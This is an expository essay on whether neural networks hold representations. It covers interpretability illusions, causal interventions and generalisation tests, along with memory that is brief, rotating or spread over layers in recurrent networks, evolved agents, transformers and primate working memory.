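Many researchers claimed that everything a network computes with, not just some variables, is a direction with a meaning people can understand. Critics call this claim the strong feature hypothesis. If it is true, a long enough list of directions would explain the network. Researchers compile such lists with sparse autoencoders, which break each state down into a small number of directions from a large dictionary. The hypothesis was influential until about 2024 and seems to have fewer defenders now.

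If each direction in a network's activation space represented one thing, distributed networks would be easy to reconcile with representation, even if individual neurons didn't line up with those directions. But a list of directions can be accurate and still misdescribe how a network works. Suppose a network represents shapes with three directions for colour and three for form. A list with nine entries might instead include "red circle", "red square" and so on. Each entry would match the right pictures, although the network has no separate state for any combination.

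Some directions may also have no meaning that people can find in the input or the output. For example, a program that repeats a step five times needs a counter, whose value makes sense only to someone who understands the program. A network could have such a variable. Intervening on it would have definite effects, but a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it might see no pattern.

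Dennett raised a deeper objection to similar views of the mind in *Styles of Mental Representation*. A chess player may have an internal picture of the board, but if using each representation required another one, the result would be the same regress as with the little person in the head. At some point the system must act in the right way without using a further representation. Dennett calls this kind of knowledge tacit. A network might "know" how a knight moves only in the sense that its weights make it choose legal moves.

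Interchange interventions can't find tacit knowledge of this sort. A knight's position differs between inputs, so an experimenter can copy it from one to another. The rule for how knights move is the same on every input, so copying it would change nothing. A network may follow the rule reliably even if the experiment finds no state for it. But the network has no internal state that carries the rule as information and can be wrong about it, so the rule fails the conditions for representation used here, though the knight's position can still meet them.

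### When an intervention succeeds for the wrong reason

Copying the value along a direction can also produce the predicted output even when the network doesn't normally use that direction. In 2024, Makelov and others showed that interventions on subspaces, including those found by distributed alignment search, can work by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended variable. They called this an interpretability illusion.

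The earlier example of the idle gender neuron, *g*, is a case of this. Copying a combination of *g* and *s* (the direction that controls the verb) made the verb plural after a singular subject.

An experimenter can detect the illusion by copying the two components separately. Copying only *g* changes a neuron that doesn't affect the output, so the verb stays singular. Copying only *s* has no effect because it is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman". In the two-neuron code, by contrast, both neurons contribute to *a* in normal operation. Copying the first raised *a* by 1.5 and copying the second raised it by 0.5, which add up to the full difference of 2 between the inputs.

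In reply to Makelov and others, Wu and others argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating interventions, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Jørgensen and others repeated the second point in 2025. The combined direction is a cause of the verb if a cause is anything that would change the output when altered, but not if a cause has to make a difference on ordinary inputs.

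The dispute about causality may not have a single answer, but the stricter standard applies to representation, because a state represents something only if the system uses it for the information it carries.

The illusion also depends on putting the network into an unusual state. After the swap, *s* is 0.5 for a singular subject, which doesn't happen on ordinary inputs in the example. Swaps are meant to combine values from different inputs, so unusual states aren't always a problem. In the two-neuron code, the swap gives *a* = 5 and *b* = 1. If some real input also has those values, the experimenter can run it and check that the network behaves the same way. Otherwise, the network's response to the swap is weaker evidence about how it normally operates.

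### Predicting what a network does on new inputs

Flexible maps, faint traces and parallel pathways all make it easier to fit an algorithm to a network. A good fit alone is therefore weak evidence of representation, since it may be due to the map's flexibility. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues put more weight on whether a located variable predicts behaviour that was not used to find it.

Testing on unseen pairs of inputs is a weak form of this, because those pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. In the name-completion task, the training and test sentences differed, but the same names could appear in both. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the random and trained models no longer looked alike.

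| Model | Map | Names shared with training | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Non-linear | Near perfect | No alignment found |
| Trained | Non-linear | Near perfect | Perfect |
| Trained | Linear | Nearly perfect | Reasonably high |

According to the paper's appendix, the learned map fails to generalise to new names, but only with the random model. The main discussion leaves out this important qualification.

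With the random model, the map had probably learned which states made the model favour particular names, which didn't help with names it hadn't seen. The trained model treats the order of the names similarly whoever the people are, so a map that finds this variable for Juana and Kristi also works for others. Testing the maps on new names therefore distinguished the model that had learned the task from the one that hadn't, which measuring fit could not do.

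Testing a state on new names is also a better way to find out what it represents. A state that changes the answer only for familiar names might represent a separate fact for each name, such as "Kristi is the giver." If the same state changes the answer for new names, it more plausibly represents "the second person named is the giver."

Huang and others (2025), in the study with changed currencies mentioned earlier, also asked whether located variables predict when a model will get new inputs right. Geiger and colleagues add that the variables helped with prediction even on versions of a task where other methods could fail. Roughly, the models succeeded when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used.

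One of the tasks asks whether a price lies between two limits. Suppose a model solves it with one variable for "above the lower limit" and another for "below the upper limit", and a researcher has located both variables using prices in US dollars. The researcher then gives the model a price of 40 Turkish lira and limits of 50 and 80 lira, without intervening. The algorithm predicts that the model will correctly answer no if the first variable is "no", and wrongly answer yes if both variables are "yes".

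During the search, the training procedure adjusts the map whenever the network and the algorithm disagree. It can't do this for the lira question, because the researcher fixes the map before seeing the answer, so a prediction of this kind can be wrong in a way that fit can't. The prediction also covers the model's mistakes. If the variable has the wrong value whenever the model gives the wrong answer, it is reasonable to say that the model misrepresented the price, which is some evidence that the error condition for representation is met.

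However, prediction alone isn't enough, because the idle gender neuron would correctly predict whether a sentence goes on to use "he" or "she" even though the model doesn't use it to choose the word. The evidence is strongest when changing the state changes the answer and the state's unaltered value also predicts the answer on new inputs. Huang and others' variables came from intervention experiments, so they have some support of both kinds.

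A variable that passes tests with new names and new currencies might still fail if the question were phrased differently, because those tests change the details of the task but not its form. Geiger and colleagues think the right restriction on maps may vary with the type of system and the task. Linear maps have done well in the language models tested so far, but they would miss the second symbol in an onion code, even if the network repeated every new sequence perfectly.

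## Experiments on states that are brief or spread over time

The interchange interventions in the previous section replaced part of a network's state at a stage the experimenter had picked, usually a layer. Some states are harder to locate because they change form from step to step, last only a moment, or exist only across several stages together. These states are a good test of the temporal form of the locatability condition, which requires us to say when a module exists.

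### Layers, steps and token positions

A boundary in time divides a network's processing into an earlier and a later part. In a feedforward network it falls between two layers, and in a recurrent network between two steps. Each activation in a transformer has both a layer and a token position, so a researcher might study layer 6 at the fourth token. An activation computed earlier doesn't always contribute to one computed later. When a transformer processes a prompt, it usually works on all the tokens at once, one layer at a time, so it computes layer 2 at token 50 before layer 3 at token 1, even though nothing at token 50 can affect token 1.

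"Unrolling" a recurrent network gives it a similar order by treating each unit at each time step as a separate copy. Every connection runs from the sending unit's copy at one step to the receiving unit's copy at the next, so the result is a feedforward network whose layers all share the same weights.

*The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) gives the rules of a network small enough to trace step by step by hand. Its units are either on or off, and logic gates connect them. One unit, node 6, is on at the next step if node 4 is off now and either sensor 0 or node 6 itself is on now. A brief signal from sensor 0 therefore switches node 6 on, and node 6 stays on until node 4 switches it off. One way to switch node 4 on is a signal from sensor 2 while node 6 is on.

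Suppose sensor 0 detects something at step 0, sensor 2 detects something at step 1, and nothing else switches node 4 on. In the unrolled network, the copies of node 6 for steps 0 to 3 are then off, on, on and off. The memory of the first signal lasts two steps and ends because the network has responded to it.

Apart from new inputs, information about the past reaches step 3 only through the state of the units at step 2. A step is therefore a complete boundary in this network, even though node 6 is part of a loop.

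### Signals in transit

That boundary is complete only because every signal takes exactly one step. Harvey thought this assumption leaves out a lot of complexity, since a physical network would need complex machinery to keep all its units on one clock. He preferred networks in which each connection has its own delay, which can be any positive number and can change just as weights do. He wrote that dividing such a network into modules that work one after another is "made far trickier".

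Suppose a pulse from unit A takes 1 second to reach unit B and 2.5 seconds to reach unit C. B passes the pulse on to C, which takes another second. If A fires for an instant at time 0, B fires at 1 second, and C fires at 2 seconds and again at 2.5 seconds.

At 1.5 seconds, no unit is active. A recording of every activation at that moment would look the same as if A had never fired, even though two signals are travelling to C. At 2.2 seconds, C has already responded to B, but A's direct signal is still travelling, so no single moment separates the earlier stage from the later one.

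One can still unroll this network in half-second steps, making the delays two and five steps long. If one delay were 1 second and another √2 seconds, no step length would fit both exactly, though a short one would come close. Another solution is to treat the boundary as an interval instead of an instant. Apart from the effect of new inputs, what A and B have done in the past 2.5 seconds determines what C will do next. Harvey's delays therefore still allow boundaries in time, but the interval may be long compared with the processing it is meant to divide.

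### A memory that rotates

A network can also keep a value while constantly changing the units that hold it. Suppose two neurons follow the rules

new n1 = −n2 and new n2 = n1.

A stored 1 then appears as (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), after which the cycle starts again.

| Step | State for a stored 1 | State for a stored −1 | What recovers the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | n1 |
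| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | n2 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | −n1 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | −n2 |

While the network stores a 1, the first neuron's activity is 1, 0, −1, 0 over steps 0 to 3, and both neurons' activity averages to zero. A researcher who averaged the recordings over time would conclude that neither neuron stores anything. A recording from a single step would be ambiguous if the researcher didn't know the step, because (0, 1) represents 1 at step 1 and −1 at step 3. But a decoder given the step recovers the right value every time.

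The stored value doesn't come from the reader here, because the reader's schedule, shown in the last column, is the same whatever the network stores. The concern that it might is fair, since flexible maps can find almost anything in a network.

A stored value therefore doesn't need a fixed location, but the network can use it only if some part of the network reads it in step with the rotation. That part could be a unit with its own four-step cycle, or a fixed unit that acts only at step 0 of each cycle. A fixed unit that read n1 at every step would get the correct value once per cycle, zero twice, and the value with its sign reversed once. A researcher who knows the current step can decode the memory even if no part of the network can, in which case the memory carries information that the network can't use.

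*Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (2023) studies trained recurrent networks that hold recent inputs in a wave of activity moving across the units. The paper compares the hidden state to a stack, where new inputs enter at one end and the wave moves older ones along so that they aren't overwritten.

In a simple version, each unit in a line passes its value to the next. After the inputs 3, 1 and 4, the line holds 4, 1 and 3. Whether a memory moves can depend on which content we ascribe to it, because the 3 has moved from the first unit to the third, while the input from two steps ago is always in the third.

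Other networks store several values at once. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) examines networks that must repeat a sequence of inputs over and over. The stored variables overlap in the hidden state, and a change of axes separates them at every point in time.

### Beer's evolved agents

Randall Beer used simulated evolution to produce controllers for a task and then analysed whatever came out. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Beer (2003) studies an agent that moves left and right while objects fall towards it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Its network has seven sensory neurons, five interneurons and two motor neurons, and there are no steps, because each neuron's state *s* changes continuously:

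τ × (rate of change of s) = −s + total input

The time constant τ sets how quickly a neuron reacts. Interneurons and motor neurons can have different time constants, so parts of the network may work at different speeds without a shared clock.

The best agent scored 97.08% on average over 10,000 random trials. It first centres the object in its field of view and then scans back and forth across it. With a circle, the scans get smaller until the agent sits underneath, while with a diamond, the agent makes a large movement away. Its path looks much the same for both shapes during the first half of the process and differs in kind only at the second reversal.

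It is hard to say when this agent represents a diamond. Its movements change its sensor readings, which in turn guide its later movements. At times, some of the information about the object's shape may be in the agent's position relative to the object rather than in its neurons. Beer concludes that the analysis challenges traditional notions of representation. On his dynamical view, how a state affects the response to later inputs matters more than any content we assign to it.

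That is a smaller departure than it sounds, because a state that changes the response to later inputs already partly meets the use condition. The remaining question is whether it changes the response because of the information it carries. Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on the study, admires the analysis and notes that Beer chose behaviour that looks, on the surface, suited to more traditional explanation.

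*Information and dynamics in brain body environment systems*, a talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, describes joint work with Paul Williams on a harder task that requires some form of memory. Agents see two falling objects in turn and must catch the second only if it is smaller than the first. Some of the evolved strategies were largely "disembodied", while others relied strongly on the body. An agent that relied on its body could, for instance, stop in a different place after a large object than after a small one. Its memory would then have a clear location and duration, but would lie partly outside the network.

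### Measuring what goes beyond the senses

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami thought Beer's original task could be done without memory, since once a network has settled into its pattern for diamonds, that pattern can drive the movement directly. They designed a version that requires memory. Blocks two or four squares wide fall diagonally, and the agent has to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. It has four sensors with a blind spot in the middle. Only three of the eight possible sensor readings reveal the block's size, so the agent must compare readings from different times.

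To measure how much an agent represents, they use the information that its internal states carry about the environment beyond what its sensors show at that moment:

R = H(E:M|S) = I(E:M) − I(E:M:S)

E stands for the state of the environment, M for the internal states and S for the sensors. I(E:M) is the information that E and M share, and I(E:M:S) is the part of it that S shares too. Marstaller and colleagues subtract this part so that devices such as cameras, whose internal states only copy what comes in, don't count as having representations.

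Some made-up cases show how the measure behaves. In each, a block is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and one internal unit is on or off.

| Internal unit | I(E:M) | R |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a sensor that shows the block's side | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Remembers the side after the sensors go blank | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Is set at random and decides which side the agent looks at | 0 bits | 1 bit |

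The bottom row is a problem for the measure. The unit's state shows where the agent is looking, so if the sensor detects a block, the state also shows which side the block is on. R is therefore one bit, although the unit was set at random and on its own carries no information about the block. It would be odd to say that the unit by itself represents the block's side, even though an agent could combine it with the sensor to work out where the block is.

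Marstaller and colleagues evolved two types of controller, a neural network and a "Markov brain" (the network of logic gates that includes node 6), for 10,000 generations in each of 200 runs per type. R rose in both as they evolved, but further in the Markov brains. Eighteen of the 200 Markov brains got all 80 test trials right, while the best neural network got 77.

At the end of the runs, Markov brains with higher R tended to perform better (a correlation of 0.55). Neural networks showed no such relationship (−0.10, not statistically significant). The researchers suggest that memories were harder to form in neural networks in this set-up. R seems to be a good predictor of performance only in the Markov brains, and even there a correlation doesn't show that the agents use the information R measures. The neural networks' actions also stayed more predictable from their sensors.

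Researchers can also use the measure to compare present internal states with earlier states of the environment. In both types of controller, the internal states carried more information about the environment one step earlier than about the present, and more still about two steps earlier, but the amount fell at three steps. Marstaller and colleagues point out that an agent needs at least two steps to tell which way a block is moving. A state at one moment can therefore represent the environment at another, and a researcher who compared it only with the present environment would underestimate what it represents.

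When they measured R separately for each unit in one Markov brain, they found that some units mainly carried one feature, such as the block's size, and others carried several. They describe representations as generally "smeared" over several nodes. A pair of units can also carry more information than the sum of what each carries alone. For example, suppose two units match when the block is moving left and differ when it is moving right, and each is on half the time in either case. Neither unit alone carries any information about the direction, but the pair carries one bit.

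Marstaller and colleagues describe the search over possible groups of units needed to find the best group for each feature, but they don't report doing it. A controller with twelve hidden and output units has 4,095 such groups, few enough to check. Their evidence for smearing therefore doesn't establish how many units each feature needs.

### Beliefs spread over layers

Transformers can spread a state over stages of processing as well as over units. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on text from simple random processes. Each process moves between hidden states and emits a token at every move. An ideal observer sees only the tokens and keeps a "belief state", which gives the probability of each hidden state. After a token x, the observer updates the belief as follows:

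η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the list of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One process that the paper uses as an illustration emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. For an observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle, two short histories give these results:

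| Tokens seen | What the process does next | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Emits a 0 or a 1, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | Emits the random bit | 1/2 | 1 |

The two beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next token, but the difference between them matters for predicting the token after that. A network that discarded the difference immediately would therefore make worse predictions later.

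Shai and colleagues looked for belief states in the residual stream, the set of activations that each token position carries from layer to layer. For a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the 64 activations in the final layer closely reproduced this fractal. The match held when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

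The result was different for a process that emits two random bits followed by their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ. This process has 36 distinct belief states, and many of them predict the same next token. A linear map could not recover the beliefs from any single layer, but it could from all the layers joined together. Distances between activations in the joined layers matched distances between beliefs well (R² = 0.95), but differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

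A toy case shows how information can be spread over layers. Suppose one layer holds two bits, x and y, the next layer holds only their XOR, and a researcher wants to recover both x and the XOR with a linear map. No weighted sum of x and y gives the XOR, and the later layer no longer contains x, so the map has to read both layers. A non-linear map could recover both values from the earlier layer alone, so "spread over layers" partly reflects the decision to allow only linear maps.

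Joining layers also gives the map more inputs, which makes a good fit easier. The researcher reads all the layers together, but it isn't obvious that anything in the transformer does. When the model processes a later token, attention in each layer draws on the earlier token's activations at the same depth. The later token's processing as a whole can therefore use information from every layer, although no single attention head has access to all of it. Whatever uses a belief spread over layers would have to be spread over layers too.

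According to Shai and colleagues, a recurrent network that predicts as well as possible must keep everything relevant to the entire future in its state at each step, because nothing else carries the past forward. A transformer, however, can use the activations of earlier tokens when it processes later ones, so a distinction can vanish before the final layer and still be available. Shai and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pal and others that found something similar in ordinary text, where information about tokens further ahead was clearest in the middle layers.

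These are small models of processes with three to five hidden states, and the beliefs needed for real language would have far more dimensions than a residual stream. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so finding them represented linearly in a trained network is a real discovery. It shows what the states carry, but the researchers say they didn't directly test whether the transformers use these states to update beliefs.

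### Changing and silent codes in the brain

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about working memory, which holds information for a few seconds. The traditional view is that neurons keep firing as long as the memory lasts. In the 2010s, several groups reported that the pattern of firing changes while the memory stays the same.

The standard test is to train a decoder on brain activity at one moment and try it at another. In the rotating memory, a decoder trained at step 0 reads n1. It succeeds at step 0, detects nothing at step 1 and gives the opposite answer at step 2. *'Activity-silent' working memory in prefrontal cortex* describes a comparable result in monkeys: decoders worked well at the moment they were trained on and relatively poorly at others. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is important for working memory.

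The change doesn't always continue for the whole delay. *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* combines three experiments, including one in which the animals had to remember a location and later look at it. The code changed rapidly while the animals processed the cue and early in the delay. Later in the delay, decoders trained at one moment worked well at others. The relations among the patterns for different memories also stayed stable while the patterns changed. The rotating memory has this property too, since the states for 1 and −1 are always 2 units apart.

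Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, argue that the code changes because this is the best way to get information into memory. If they are right, the early changes have more to do with getting an item into memory than with keeping it there. Stability also seems to matter for individual neurons. Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex*, compared four prefrontal regions and found the strongest memory signals in one region, among neurons whose activity was naturally more stable over time.

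A more radical proposal is that a memory can last without ongoing activity. *Scene Buildup From Latent Memory Representations Across Eye Movements* explains that brief changes in the strength of connections between neurons may store it. Suppose a connection normally has a strength of 1, and storing an item raises it to 1.5. While the sending neuron is silent, the receiving neuron gets 0 whether or not the item is stored. If the sender fires a signal of 1, the receiver gets 1.5 instead of 1, and the difference reveals the memory.

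Researchers have tried this on people and monkeys by presenting a neutral stimulus during the delay. The brain's response to the same stimulus differs depending on what the subject is remembering. *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography* reports such a response in scalp recordings from subjects remembering the orientation of a pattern. The response didn't resemble the activity the pattern itself had produced, so a decoder trained on one failed on the other.

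Such a response shows that something in the brain differed before the neutral stimulus arrived, but it does not show that the neurons were silent. *Role of Prefrontal Persistent Activity in Working Memory*, a sceptical review, argues that some neurons may have kept firing too weakly to show up in an average over all the neurons. It says that no one has yet demonstrated a case in which persistent activity is truly absent.

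If silent memories exist, a search for vehicles only among activations would miss some. The vehicle of a silent memory would be a connection strength, which can carry information, affect what the network does next, and be wrong. Ramsey and colleagues objected to identifying beliefs with dispositions because their network's dispositions couldn't be separated. A temporary change to particular connections might be easier to separate, though the scalp recordings can't show whether it is.

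### Does a representation have to last?

The three conditions for representation don't include duration. Node 6 in the Markov brain can hold its information for two steps and still affect what follows. By these conditions, it is a much better candidate for a representation than the idle gender neuron from earlier sections, which could stay on for an entire conversation without ever affecting the output.

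But a state has to last long enough for something to respond to it, and the time needed depends on what receives it. In Beer's equation, a neuron with time constant τ that starts at 0 and receives an input of 1 for a time *t* reaches 1 − e^(−t/τ). If the input lasts 0.1 seconds, a neuron with a time constant of 0.1 seconds reaches 0.63, while one with a time constant of 10 seconds reaches only 0.01. If every neuron that receives a brief state is slow, its brevity does count against calling it a representation, because the network can then hardly use it later.

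Some vehicles may exist only over a stretch of time. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, defines representations as "states or state sequences" with content, and gives the example of a spike train, a series of electrical pulses from a neuron. Two pulses 5 milliseconds apart could mean one thing and two pulses 10 milliseconds apart another, even though the sending neuron looks the same in both cases at the moment of the second pulse. Harvey similarly complained that researchers read neurons only by their firing rates, although experiments showed that the timing of single pulses can matter. For such a code to be read, another part of the system has to keep some trace of the first pulse until the second arrives.

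Marstaller and colleagues have a stricter view of time. Following the philosopher John Haugeland, they think a representation stands in for something the senses no longer detect, so it must outlast the input. If the whole image counts as the sensors' state, R is always zero in a feedforward image classifier, because the image fully determines the internal activations and they can't add any information to it. By this measure, the classifier represents nothing, even if one of its directions tracks dogs, controls the answer "dog" and is sometimes wrong.

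This seems too strict, because sorting images into dogs and other things goes beyond the copying that a camera does. A transformer's R depends on what counts as its senses. If they include the whole text so far, R is again zero. If they include only the latest token, any information the model keeps about the meaning of earlier tokens can count toward R, even though the model is the same.
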